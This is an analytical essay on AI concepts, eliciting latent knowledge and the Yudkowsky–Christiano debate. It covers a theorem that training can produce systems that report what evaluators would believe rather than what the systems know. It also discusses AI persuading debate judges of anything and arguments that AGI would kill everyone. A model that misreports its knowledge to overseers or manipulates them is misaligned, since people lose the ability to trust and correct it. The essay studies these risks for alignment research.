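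The network's concepts are at least partly human, because people chose its inputs and outputs. *Nature* published the referees' reports on Alet's *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026), which presents the network. One referee lists six atmospheric quantities at each of 13 heights and six more at the surface, or 84 numbers for every point on a grid covering the Earth. Another referee pointed out that training rewarded the network for getting each quantity right at each place separately. It could therefore predict each value well and still get the physical relationships between the quantities wrong. After revisions, this referee was mostly satisfied.

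How the network gets from input to output is less clear. Meteorologists had thought that forecasting a storm's strength required very fine detail, because the processes that drive it take place around the storm's core. The network does it with grid squares 28 kilometres across, which Google DeepMind describes as a hundred times coarser than the data traditional models use. The company says that this surprised scientists and that fully explaining it is an open research question. This is a small, real example of what Christiano and colleagues described, because gradient descent found a way to do something useful that scientists can't yet fully explain.

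Forecasters have nevertheless learned from it that coarse data contain enough information to predict a storm's strength. They can also learn where a network goes wrong. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI weather models persistently underestimate how strong storms are. According to Local 10, the correction cut the error of the European forecasting centre's AI model to a third in tests on the 2025 season. It is useful to know that a model's estimates run low, but this reveals little about what the model has learned. Google DeepMind has released its own model for anyone to study, so outsiders can now look for the explanation.

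Hurricanes are only weak evidence that gradient descent outperforms science in general. The network relied on existing science, since its global training data come from a reconstruction of past weather that combines measurements with a physics-based model, and experts compiled the storm records. Weather also provides decades of examples and quick feedback, because a storm's path is known within days. And the network covers only one subject. Christiano and colleagues mention the hope that developers will need gradient descent only for such well-defined models, but they don't rely on it because they are concerned with the worst case.

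The short feedback loop also removes most of the SmartVault problem. The network predicts where a storm will go, which is what forecasters want to know, and they can correct its errors once they observe the weather. In the SmartVault case, the camera may never reveal what the owners want to know.

### What the impossibility result proves

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the owners' problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets that also include variables for the AI system's decisions and for the scores it is trained to maximise.

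In one of their examples, a system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects these measurements but is not included in the reports. The developers cannot observe it either, so their feedback cannot depend directly on whether the sun was shining. But the system may be able to infer this, and the developers would like it to report its best guess.

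The paper distinguishes truth from honesty. Let Y be the thing in question, such as whether the sun was shining, and let o be everything the system observes. The answer y is truthful if Y = y in reality. It is honest if

P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o) for every other possible answer y′,

where P is the probability according to the system's own model of the world. A football referee who trusts a linesman with a 99% record, and so repeats one of his rare mistakes, is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that the two coincide for a system that is capable enough and has enough information to determine the answer. This makes it tempting to reward true answers and expect honesty to follow.

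But somebody has to decide which answers are true. Suppose an engineer checks a system's judgments about whether code is correct. If the engineer makes mistakes that the system can learn to predict, such as always overlooking one kind of bug, the system scores highest by repeating them. Friedl and colleagues prove that every system that performs optimally in training will then give the answer the engineer would give, even where it has learned that answer is wrong. Random slips need not have this effect, because the system cannot predict them.

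Their main theorem covers an engineer who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the engineer labels 1,000 training examples correctly, a system that gives the true answer scores 1,000, and so does one that gives the answer the engineer would judge to be true. When both are later given a program with a bug the engineer would miss, the first labels it faulty and the second labels it correct. No result from training could have told them apart. If the training method does not favor any of the systems that perform optimally in training, it may produce either one.

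That is a weaker result than the title suggests. The theorem shows that dishonesty may result but doesn't give a probability. A method that produced an honest system 999 times out of 1,000 would be consistent with it. The theorem also assumes indifference between solutions with the same score, but real training methods favour some over others. The penalties that Christiano and colleagues examined were attempts to make them favour honest ones. The result covers only methods that judge a system by its behaviour, so developers could instead base their feedback on the network's internal states, using tools that read them. Or they could give the evaluator better instruments, much as Galle's telescope helped astronomers, though some facts will probably always remain out of reach.

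The theorem also assumes that the developers and the system share all their variables, so it does not cover ontology mismatch. Even a system that thought entirely in human concepts could therefore know things that its developers could not get it to report, because it knew more than they did. Alien concepts would add a difficulty that Friedl and colleagues raise but do not try to solve. If a question concerns something that has no counterpart in the system's model of the world, it is unclear what an honest answer would be.

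## 2022: Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues treated an AI that knows things people cannot find out as a danger to prepare for, but they did not predict it, as Yudkowsky did. His *AGI Ruin*, posted on the online forum LessWrong on 5 June 2022, lists 43 points about why artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any kind of intellectual work, will probably kill everyone. Points 30, 32 and 33 concern how such a system would understand the world. Christiano replied on 19 June.

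### From unknown facts to alien concepts

Point 30 is about plans. Yudkowsky believed that somebody would have to use an AGI for a "pivotal act", a single large action that stops anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. In the copy of the list published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, his example is burning all GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He did not recommend this, and used it only to show roughly how powerful the system would have to be. People cannot do anything like this today, so an AI that could plan it must know something they don't, if only that a series of actions would work. People therefore could not foresee all the plan's effects from their own knowledge.

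Elsewhere in the list, Yudkowsky imagines showing people in the thirteenth century a correct design for an air conditioner. They would not understand why the air came out cold, because the design relies on physics they don't know.

In point 32, Yudkowsky argues that words only trace people's real thoughts, and that much of thinking happens beneath them, where no dataset can record it. A doctor might write "patient looks unwell" without being able to list the signs that prompted the note. A system that only imitated such notes would lack whatever allowed the doctor to notice that the patient was unwell. Yudkowsky concludes that it is hard, and probably impossible, to train a powerful system entirely by having it imitate human words. He allows one exception, a system powerful enough to contain inner intelligences that figure people out, but he does not count that as imitating human thought.

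In point 33, Yudkowsky writes that an AI's thoughts are not built from the concepts people use, and that the AI is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He applies this even to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Nobody could interpret the numbers inside it, and he thought that even if someone could, what they found would very likely not translate into human thinking.

Yudkowsky lists these points separately, but they fit together into one argument:

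1. An AI that can carry out a decisive plan must know important things that people do not.
2. Human text records only part of human thought, so imitating text cannot produce such an AI by itself.
3. Something else must therefore shape its thinking, such as training on results, or a mind that forms inside the network in order to predict people.
4. Nothing in that process favours human concepts, so the AI will probably not use them.

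We can infer little about an AI's concepts from the first step. A guest who learns the combination to a hotel safe knows something the other guests don't, but it is only a six-digit number that anyone can check by trying the door. A decisive plan could likewise combine many ordinary facts that nobody had put together. The second step depends on the word "entirely", since a system might still get most of its thinking from text and the rest from elsewhere.

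The fourth step matters most to the view that AI will understand the world in an alien way, and it has the least support. Two other points in *AGI Ruin* seem to count against it. According to point 21, questions about what the world is like have something close to a single answer, and observations correct any system that predicts wrongly. *AGI Ruin* adds in point 22 that a fairly simple core structure explains why general intelligence works. If so, different minds might end up thinking alike.

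Yudkowsky can answer that two minds may make the same predictions using different concepts. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from cycles they found in old records, while modern astronomers calculate them from the orbits of the Earth and Moon. But modern astronomers can easily understand the Babylonian method. To support point 33, Yudkowsky also needs a reason why an AI's concepts would be too different to translate, and his list does not give one.

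### Learning to think by predicting people

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that AI systems will ultimately be "wildly superhuman". Both therefore expected AI to understand far more than people one day, but they disagreed about what the systems that first transform the world would be like.

In disagreement 22, Christiano calls this "very unclear" and says Yudkowsky is "wildly overconfident". Christiano gives three reasons why AI might turn out less alien than Yudkowsky expected, or have less need for superhuman understanding, but he does not claim that it will think like people.

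The first concerns feedback loops. Christiano thought AI systems might learn much of how to think by predicting humans, even if language is only a "uselessly shallow shadow" of human thought. Suppose a biologist spends six months on an experiment that fails, then writes 1,000 words about what went wrong. A system that ran the experiment would wait six months for a yes or a no, which carries at most one bit on average. A system that predicts the report gets a correction after every word. If each word contains three bits that the system could not already predict, it gets 3,000 bits from the report in a moment.

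Many of those bits are about phrasing and spelling. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, raises this objection to imitation in her *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*. But some of the bits reflect how the biologist reasoned. If the report describes a cloudy sample and an open window, a system that can work out what probably happened will better predict the word "contamination".

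This is a good argument that text can teach reasoning efficiently, but a weaker one that the network will reason internally as humans do, because it may learn its own method of predicting the right word, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does for addition.

In disagreement 20, Christiano responded to Yudkowsky's claim about imitation, which he found fairly plausible but not at all obvious. He pointed out that developers have many options between copying each step of a person's reasoning and training only on final outcomes. For example, they could have a system imitate written proofs and then reward it for correct complete proofs. He thought there was something like a 50-50 chance that imitating human thought would be economically competitive when AI begins to transform the world, meaning that developers who relied on it would not fall far behind those who used other methods. In his view, five years of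 progress in language models had raised that chance.

### Science that people could follow

Christiano also thought it quite possible that AI systems would build most of their scientific knowledge by explicit reasoning and inquiry that people would recognise as science, even if their minds were quite different from ours. For example, an AI might suspect that copper in the water supply is ruining an enzyme. People might not be able to tell what inside the network produced the idea. But if the AI predicts that filtering the water will solve the problem, tests the enzyme with and without the filter, and reports both results, a chemist can follow the argument and repeat the test.

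On this view, an AI could have alien concepts and still produce knowledge that people can share. The difficulty from 2021 remains, however, because gradient descent might still take fewer resources than science. A footnote to the same reply lists this concern among ten difficulties that Christiano thought *AGI Ruin* covered less thoroughly than his own group's work or missed altogether. He wrote that AI systems might then inevitably understand things people don't, even if they were trying to help people do science. He therefore took both outcomes seriously, and which one occurs may depend largely on the resources needed to produce explanations.

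### Large projects made of small tasks

Christiano's third reason, which he considered the most important, was that he expected the "huge structural advantages" of AI systems to transform the world well before the systems needed superhuman understanding or new tricks for thinking. At that point, even systems with a very unusual mix of abilities might be worse than people in many important ways.

In disagreement 15, Christiano describes how such systems could do impressive work. Developers would train them on small tasks with short feedback loops, then combine the resulting abilities in large projects. Many people would work on these projects at first, but the work would gradually be automated. Christiano was replying to point 11 in Yudkowsky's list. In the MIRI copy of that list, Yudkowsky argues that an AI cannot learn to build nanotechnology by failing at it a million times, because that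 would be too expensive, so it must learn on cheaper tasks and generalise far beyond them.

In Christiano's account, the system does not have to make that leap alone. Nobody can run a million vaccine programmes as practice, but a system can practise some of the tasks involved millions of times, such as reading papers, writing analysis code and spotting errors in a protocol. The workers on a programme also share what they learn in documents that others can read.

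Combining tasks only works if errors don't accumulate. Suppose a project has 100 steps that must all succeed, and the system gets each one right 99% of the time. If errors are independent, the project succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If reviewers catch and repair nine errors out of ten, each step succeeds 99.9% of the time and the project about 90% of the time. Christiano's proposal therefore depends on good checking as well as cheap labour. Elsewhere in his reply, he argues that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field.

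In *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, Kosoy doubted that people could divide the work of building a defence against dangerous AI into pieces that they could check separately. She argued that a reviewer can check a formal proof one line at a time, but an unfamiliar informal argument may require the reader to learn a new way of thinking first, which nobody can learn from one small piece.

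Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, questioned in a comment on Christiano's post whether disagreement 15 answered Yudkowsky. He read Yudkowsky's point 11 as the claim that a system trained on easy tasks either stays too weak to build nanotechnology or learns a general core of intelligence, in which case it kills people once they get it to try building it. Shah was not confident in this reading. If it is correct, Christiano needs to show that many systems with limited abilities can together carry out a powerful project without any of them acquiring that core.

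### The clause Christiano withdrew

Disagreement 22 originally included a claim about alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Christiano wrote that AI's structural advantages would also make human contributions to alignment obsolete before AI had superhuman understanding of much of the world. The post now marks this clause as retracted.

Shah's comment prompted the change. He mostly agreed with disagreement 22, but pointed out that making human contributions obsolete is a high bar if taken literally. He was not confident that AI would meet that bar before it had a superintelligent understanding of the world. Christiano replied that his own claim was incorrect. He still thought AI might contribute a lot to alignment compared with people, but that people would probably have plenty to add because the two have different strengths.

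The original claim did not fit well with the rest of the paragraph. If AI systems are worse than people in many important ways, people can probably help with the tasks those weaknesses affect. For example, if AI systems do 95 of every 100 hours of alignment research and people spend the other five spotting mistakes that the systems regularly miss, the people are not obsolete.

The main argument still holds despite the retraction, since AI can transform the world without replacing everyone in it. But the retraction implies that speed and low cost only let a system that lacks understanding do more of the work it can already do, and someone else still has to do the rest.

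### Research and persuasion

Disagreement 25 is about the order in which AI will gain particular abilities. As Christiano understood him, Yudkowsky expected any AI capable of a pivotal act to also be very good at manipulating people. Having two such systems debate a question before human judges would then be pointless, because either could persuade the judges of anything.

Christiano answered that a mind with a human ability profile would become superhuman at research and at persuasion around the same time, and either could come first. He gave several reasons to expect research to come first if developers want that. Developers would train the systems mainly on research and give them tools designed for it. Many AI systems would also work on a research problem together, while a system trying to win a debate would often be on its own.

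Christiano also believed, though only "very weakly", that AI would have a comparative advantage in research, because research is so unlike what humans are adapted to. People have persuaded one another throughout their history but have run controlled experiments for only a few centuries. This last reason depends on AI having a different profile of abilities from humans. An AI that was brilliant at research but clumsy with people would fit Christiano's view well, so he was not simply arguing that AI will understand the world as humans do.

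### How other researchers responded

Several commenters on Christiano's post agreed with him that Yudkowsky was too confident. One was Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had debated Yudkowsky. Ngo recalled that Yudkowsky had often said he found it hard to explain his ideas. Ngo argued that Yudkowsky would have found this easier if he understood the ideas well enough to justify his confidence.

That does not quite follow, because people can know things they cannot explain. Native speakers of English know that "a red big car" sounds wrong, though few can state the rule. But they have heard millions of correct sentences, and nobody has comparable experience of superhuman AI. Christiano made a similar point about mathematicians, whose hunches about a theorem may be excellent because they have proved many others. When two mathematicians disagree about a theorem, they settle it by trying to prove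 the theorem. Christiano wanted Yudkowsky to offer either explicit arguments or predictions that turned out better than other people's.

In August 2022, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team published their views in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. Points 30, 32 and 33 were among the most controversial. One member agreed that highly intelligent AI would have alien concepts. Another thought that people knew too little about neural networks to say, and that what they did know was ambiguous. A third disagreed, thinking the natural abstraction hypothesis was probably true. The hypothesis is that very different minds studying the same world will settle on largely the same concepts.

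The same eight people mostly agreed with Yudkowsky that human ability is no upper limit for AI and that a powerful AI would search through options people never consider, but they were divided over whether its concepts would be alien. The group was small and came from one company, and some members rated short summaries instead of the original points. Two members objected to point 30 for reasons that had little to do with alien minds. One thought that checking a plan is easier than producing it, and the other rejected the idea of a pivotal act.

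Kosoy wrote her *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* for LessWrong's retrospective on the posts of 2022. She sorted researchers into "Prosers", who expect gradual progress and want to learn from experiments on existing systems, and "Poets", who expect sudden jumps and trust theory more. She counted herself and Yudkowsky among the Poets, but was "quite sympathetic" to the charge that he was overconfident, and cited Christiano's disagreements 20 and 22 among the examples. She thought Prosers were often overconfident too, though Christiano less than most.

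Kosoy's main reply on Yudkowsky's behalf is that uncertainty makes failure more likely than a lucky improvement. If engineers overlook something important in the design of a rocket, it is much more likely to explode than to use less fuel. That is a good reason to be careful with an AI whose concepts nobody understands, but it does not make those concepts more likely to be alien. Kosoy also believed that humans have several key abilities that AI then lacked, and that developers would need new kinds of algorithm to reproduce them. If she is right, language models may be a poor guide to the systems Yudkowsky and Christiano were arguing about, whichever side the models seem to support.

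Yudkowsky objected to the label "Poet". He commented that he did not think anyone could solve the problem on paper, and that he wanted humanity to stop and augment its own intelligence first.

### What each side should expect

The two positions lead to different expectations about later systems, and these expectations apply at different times. Point 30 covers only systems powerful enough for a pivotal act, so a weaker system that knows little beyond what people know is no evidence against it. Point 33 already covered GPT-3, so researchers can test it on any network they can look inside. Christiano's arguments are about the period when AI first transforms the world, so a far stranger system arriving long afterwards would not refute them. He found the outcomes in the right-hand column plausible but was not sure of them.

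| | If Yudkowsky is right | If Christiano's alternatives are right |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human text | Cannot produce a powerful system by imitation alone | Teaches AI much of how to think |
| Concepts inside the network | Mostly do not translate into human ones | Could be familiar or quite different |
| New scientific knowledge | Decisive plans rest on facts people do not know and cannot fully check | Comes mostly from hypotheses, tests and arguments that people can follow |
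| When AI first transforms the world | It understands many things people do not | It is still worse than people in many important ways, but fast and cheap |
| Research and persuasion | An AI capable of decisive plans is also very good at manipulating people | Superhuman research may well come before superhuman persuasion |

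## What a system learns by predicting human text

Christiano thought AI systems might learn much of how to think by predicting people. Yudkowsky thought that imitating human words could not by itself produce a powerful system. Both claims depend on what predictive pretraining rewards.

### The prediction objective

Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the network gives a probability to every token that could come next. For a text of n tokens, w₁ to wₙ, its error is

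L = −(1/n) × [log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)],

where each P is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. With logarithms to base 2, the error is in bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, a token with a probability of 1/16 costs 4 bits, and a token the network was certain of costs nothing.

Suppose a story contains the sentence "Ann broke five of her twelve eggs, so she had seven left." Two networks, one of which can subtract, might predict the last five words as follows. The numbers are made up.

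| Next word | Cannot subtract | Cost in bits | Can subtract | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | 1/4 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| she | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| had | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| seven | 1/16 | 4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| left | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Average | | 1.8 | | 1.2 |

Even the second network can't predict "seven" with certainty, because the writer might have written "only seven" or "7". Nobody labelled the sentence for either network as containing a sum. Subtraction lowers the error, so gradient descent favours weights that subtract or do something else with the same result.

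### A correction at every word

The first network's loss is highest at the word "seven", so training corrects it most strongly at the step it got wrong. Long projects rarely give such specific feedback, because a failure does not show which of many decisions caused it. Training on a written account of the project, however, corrects the network at every word.

However, the corrections show what the writer wrote, which may be wrong. If a team blames a failed project on a faulty pump when the real cause was a bad batch of chemicals, training makes the network more likely to predict "pump". The failure itself provides much less information, but that information comes from the world rather than someone's opinion of it.

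Christiano granted that language might be only a shallow shadow of thought. Still, many shadows together can reveal a lot. A single X-ray image may not show which of two bones is in front, but a CT scanner combines hundreds of X-ray measurements from different angles to reconstruct the body in three dimensions. Similarly, the same kind of reasoning can lie behind a textbook's worked solution, a student's wrong answer and an argument on a forum. A network can predict all three better by modeling that reasoning than by learning a separate rule of thumb for each.

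But Yudkowsky's point about thinking that is never written down still applies, and a network could also learn a process different from human thinking that produces the same text.

### Predicting a writer and being one

Yudkowsky used the same image to argue for an alien mind in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (April 2023), which is about OpenAI's GPT family of language models. He credited the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever with the idea that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes that cast it as a shadow. He added that predicting a process can be much harder than carrying it out.

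Yudkowsky argued that predicting a text may take more ability than writing it. His example is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The writer can easily multiply 89 by 97 to get 8,633, but a network predicting the page is given 8,633 first and has to work out which primes produced it. Yudkowsky did not expect a GPT to manage this for large primes.

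More ordinary text is hard to predict for similar reasons. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in a laboratory, which the scientists may not have known in advance. Somebody may have spent an hour writing a verse that the network must predict one token at a time, with a fixed number of computational steps for each. People also make mistakes, and the network has to predict which ones. Yudkowsky compares the network to an actress who correctly guesses her character's errors and performs them, without necessarily being as error-prone as the character.

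He concludes that the training task is different from and harder than being a human, so it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do.

The examples show that a network learning to predict human text need not stop at human ability. They give less evidence that it will think differently from humans. One reader objected that this second conclusion depends only on how the tasks differ, not on how hard they are. The reader also noted that Yudkowsky had retreated in the comments to a weaker claim, that being human is not enough to solve the network's task. Other commenters replied that he had meant this all along. But humans also face tasks that no human can do perfectly, and they still think like humans while attempting them.

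A network doesn't have to predict perfectly. Gradient descent finds whatever lowers the error. Lists of primes make up very little of what people write, and far more of it resembles a message explaining why somebody is late for work. A rough model of how people think may be the most efficient way to predict such text.

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander argues that people confuse two levels of description. At the level where an AI predicts the next token, a human brain predicts its next sensation. But a woman working out her taxes is doing arithmetic, and it would be odd to say she is predicting sensations. If Alexander is right, the training objective alone cannot show whether a network thinks like a person or in an alien way.

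### The cost of irrelevant detail

In her review of Christiano's reply, Kosoy objects that imitation is inefficient because the training objective does not indicate which features of a text matter. A network answering a factual question can phrase the answer in many ways and use British or American spelling. The user cares only whether the answer is right, but the training error counts a wrong guess about spelling in the same way as a wrong guess about the fact. Training can even reward a false answer if people usually give it.

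In the sentence about eggs, learning to subtract saves three of the first network's nine bits. The other six concern wording, and a network can devote much of its capacity to reducing them. Kosoy concludes that imitating people well enough to solve a task is much harder than solving the task directly, so a system designed for the task would need far fewer resources.

This argument is convincing for a single narrow task, since a chess program can play well without predicting what chess players say about their openings. It is less convincing for a system meant to do many things, because a detail that is irrelevant to one question can matter to another. For example, a writer who spells "colour" with a "u" probably also uses 4/5 to mean the fourth of May. Developers also pay to pretrain a network once, on text that already exists, and then use it for thousands of tasks.

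Kosoy accepts that developers can start with imitation and then train the system on results, as they now routinely do. But she points out that the system then no longer simulates humans. If her argument about cost is right, competition will push developers away from the kind of training most likely to produce human-like thinking.

### Larger models and human readers

People read predictable words faster, so researchers can use reading times to check how closely a network's predictions match people's. They measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, −log P(word | earlier words), the quantity that the training objective averages. If the network predicts words much as readers do, the surprisal it assigns to each word should help predict how long they spend on it.

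Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested how well surprisal from 17 models predicts human reading times. The models came from three families and ranged from 124 million to 66 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. One set of reading times came from 181 people who read ten stories at their own pace, and the other came from tracking the eyes of ten people as they read 67 newspaper editorials. The researchers first predicted the times from simple facts such as word length, then measured how much each model's surprisal improved the prediction.

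In all three families, the smallest model helped most in predicting reading times, and each larger model helped less than the one before, even though it was better at predicting the text. The larger models especially underestimated how long people spend on nouns, adjectives and names. A network trained on thousands of articles about Mongolia may assign "Ulaanbaatar" a high probability as the next word, but most readers will slow down for it.

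The amount of training text has a similar effect. In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023), the same researchers found that most models of modern size predicted human reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, and then became less accurate. Pythia, one family of models they studied, was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the peak came less than 1% of the way through its training.

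We would expect this from Yudkowsky's argument, since a network that keeps improving at prediction will surpass human readers. But reading times may measure only a shallow part of reading. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) compared several kinds of prediction with eye movements from 470 people. How common a word is, and how often it follows the previous word, matched reading times better than statistics over longer strings of words did. The Pythia models' predictions matched reading times best at about the point in training when they most resembled these simple statistics.

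Michaelov and Levy's explanation is that readers usually leave a word in under a quarter of a second, so the eye has to start preparing its next movement before the brain has finished fitting the previous words together. Someone reading a detective story may move on from the murderer's name at the usual speed and gasp a moment later. If they are right, the predictions of a large model that uses the whole story to predict the name fit the reader's eye movements poorly but may be closer to what the reader understands on reflection.

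### Comparing networks with brains

Researchers can also compare networks with people using brain recordings instead of eye movements. They record brain activity while people read or listen, give a network the same text, and test whether a weighted sum of the network's internal activity can predict the recordings.

In *From Language to Cognition* (2025), AlKhamissi and colleagues tracked this match in models of eight sizes, at 34 points during training, up to 300 billion tokens. The match with the brain's language network, a set of regions that respond to language, developed along with the models' grasp of grammar. It was less closely related to their knowledge of the world and their reasoning, which kept improving throughout training. Once the models surpassed human proficiency in language, getting better at predicting the next word no longer went with a closer match to the brain.

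The researchers describe this as models outgrowing the human language network. People do much of their reasoning in other parts of the brain, so the models have not necessarily outgrown human thought. Comparing models with the language network cannot show whether their later improvement resembles what happens in those other parts or nothing in the brain.

The measures can also give conflicting results. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) notes that larger models predict reading times worse even though their internal representations are richer. A match can also result partly from the method of comparison. *Path to Intelligence* (Ngo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model with electrode recordings from patients who pressed a button when a target changed colour. The model received only a written timeline of each trial, but the researchers could convert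 its internal states into something close to the recordings. Their converter was a neural network with several layers, trained on those recordings, so it may have produced some of the resemblance.

### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 that was trained further on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. In these experiments, 60,092 people made more than ten million choices. Some participants gambled on slot machines with unknown payouts, for example, and others memorised lists.

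They held back the data from a tenth of the participants and measured how well Centaur predicted those participants' choices. The score is again the average of −log P, but with natural logarithms. Lower is better. The last column converts each score into the typical probability given to the choice a person made.

| Model | Average −log P | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
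| Models that psychologists designed for particular experiments | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one of the experiments that tested both. It also beat them when the story in a familiar task changed from spaceships to magic carpets. In economic games, it correctly predicted human players 64% of the time, but artificial players with matched statistics only 35% of the time. People show the same pattern, so Centaur seems to have learned something specific to humans.

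Llama's score bears more directly on Christiano's argument, because Llama was pretrained on general text and still came close, on average, to models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. It had evidently learned a good deal about how people choose by predicting text.

Centaur may not choose the way people do. Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and colleagues tested it outside its usual experiments. According to a news story in *Science*, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually recall about seven. When asked to react quickly, it gave a time of one millisecond, which is impossible for a person. Bowers and colleagues object in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that nothing in the model imposes the basic limits of human cognition, and that predicting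 behavior successfully does not explain it.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the instructions in the four tasks where Centaur did best. In one version they deleted the instructions, and in another they told Centaur always to answer J. Centaur still predicted people's real choices better than the psychologists' models did on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding deleted everything except the past choices, Centaur still outperformed those models on two tasks. It predicted best with the original text, but Liu and Ding infer that it relies on superficial patterns, such as whether a person tends to repeat the last choice.

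Deleting the instructions gives better evidence for this than making them misleading. The misleading instructions said to always answer J, but the transcript showed that participants did not always do so. A human asked to predict what participants did, as Centaur is, might also have ignored the instructions.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) found that other language models could match people about as well as Centaur on one well-known task, without training on it, if they received a description of how the task works. Very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, as aeroplanes and birds both fly. Centaur's training rewarded it only for matching people's choices, so the match is weak evidence of how it arrives at them. Its 256-digit memory suggests that at least one part of the mechanism is not human.

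### Language and reasoning

Memory may explain many of the differences between language models and people, since a network has exact access to every earlier word while a person has to hold the sentence in mind. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026), a review of recent experiments, considers sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car." Readers have to connect "man" with "holds", and they find this harder as more phrases intervene. In one early test, several language models did worse than chance on sentences like this. In a later test, a model with 70 billion parameters was first shown two examples and outperformed people on almost all such sentences.

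People cope with limited memory by ignoring some information, and models ignore less. When people rate how natural a sentence sounds, reading other text first pushes their ratings towards the middle of the scale, but looking at a picture first has little or no effect. In an experiment that Lappin reports, the picture did affect the ratings of a language model that could process images. The model's ratings agreed closely with human ones overall, so this difference would have been easy to miss.

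In another study, people and five models wrote stories for sequences of film images. The human stories scored 0.50 on a combined measure of coherence, and the best models scored 0.45. The human stories were also harder to predict. For one of the models, guessing the next token in a human story was on average like choosing among 14 equally likely options, compared with three or four for stories by other models. Part of this gap may come from training after pretraining, which can make models favour safe wording.

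Lappin is more sceptical about reasoning, and concludes that language models rely mainly on sophisticated pattern recognition and generalise poorly. Much of the evidence is too old to support that conclusion about current systems. It includes tests of BERT, a model from 2018, and planning puzzles that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 could not solve as the number of items grew. Nobody gave those puzzles to people, so the results do not show that people would have done better.

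In a medical study from the review, Claude 3.5 answered 76.8% of quiz questions about brain scans correctly and outperformed two of three human experts. It got the same score when the researchers removed the scans and left only the written descriptions. Claude evidently based its diagnoses on the reported symptoms, so its score was not evidence that it could read a scan.

### Human-like characters

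Many people know language models only as assistants that say "I", apologise and seem pleased when a task goes well. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (2026) attributes this behaviour to how the models are trained. To predict text, a network has to predict many kinds of character, including real people, figures in novels and robots in science fiction. Later training selects one of these characters, a helpful assistant, and refines it. On this account, users who talk to Claude are talking to a character that the network produces.

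This would explain behaviour that makes little sense for a computer program. In 2025, while running a small shop in Anthropic's office, Claude told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. A human shopkeeper might say that, and the network behind Claude had learned its characters from human writing.

But the character can be human-like while the network that produces it is not. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explains a sum by saying it carried the 1, it gives the explanation a human character would give, but the network used a different method. A character may also lack information that the network can produce. If a user asks for a medieval physician, the character may recommend bleeding for a fever, although the same network can describe how antibiotics work. Anthropic leaves open how much of an assistant's behaviour the character accounts for.

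Models can also imitate a particular person's writing without reproducing how that person thinks. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, collected papers by 217 AI researchers. They asked models to approach a problem from each researcher's latest topic as that researcher would. Another AI model scored the answers from 1 to 5 on several measures, including whether they started from the researcher's usual premises. On that measure, Llama 3.1 scored 3.03 with no information about the researcher and 3.02 after seeing the researcher's papers on earlier topics. Only the researcher's papers on the latest topic helped much, raising the score to 3.55.

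Llama 3.1 thus seems to have picked up what the researchers thought about a subject more easily than how they approached a new subject. The test is rough, because an AI model did the scoring and a paper's introduction is a polished account of how its author reasoned. It also covers only what a model can learn from a few papers it is given, and pretraining on billions of pages may teach more.

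## Do networks and people form the same concepts?

A network can predict what people write without using the same concepts they do. In 2022, Yudkowsky expected an AI's concepts to be mostly untranslatable. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts roughly the opposite, that different minds will share most of their concepts. Researchers have since gathered evidence by comparing the internal states of many networks with one another and with human judgements.

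### Why different minds might share concepts

John Wentworth, the AI safety researcher most associated with the natural abstraction hypothesis, divided it into three claims in 2021. The first is that most details of a physical system don't affect anything far away, so a short summary is enough to predict the system's effects there. The second is that human concepts are largely summaries of this kind, and the third is that many kinds of minds will find approximately the same summaries.

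A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but someone who wants to know whether a sealed bottle will burst in a fire can ignore their individual positions. The pressure inside and the strength of the glass are enough. In symbols, let X be the exact state of a system and Y the things that happen elsewhere. A summary S(X) works if

P(Y | X) ≈ P(Y | S(X)),

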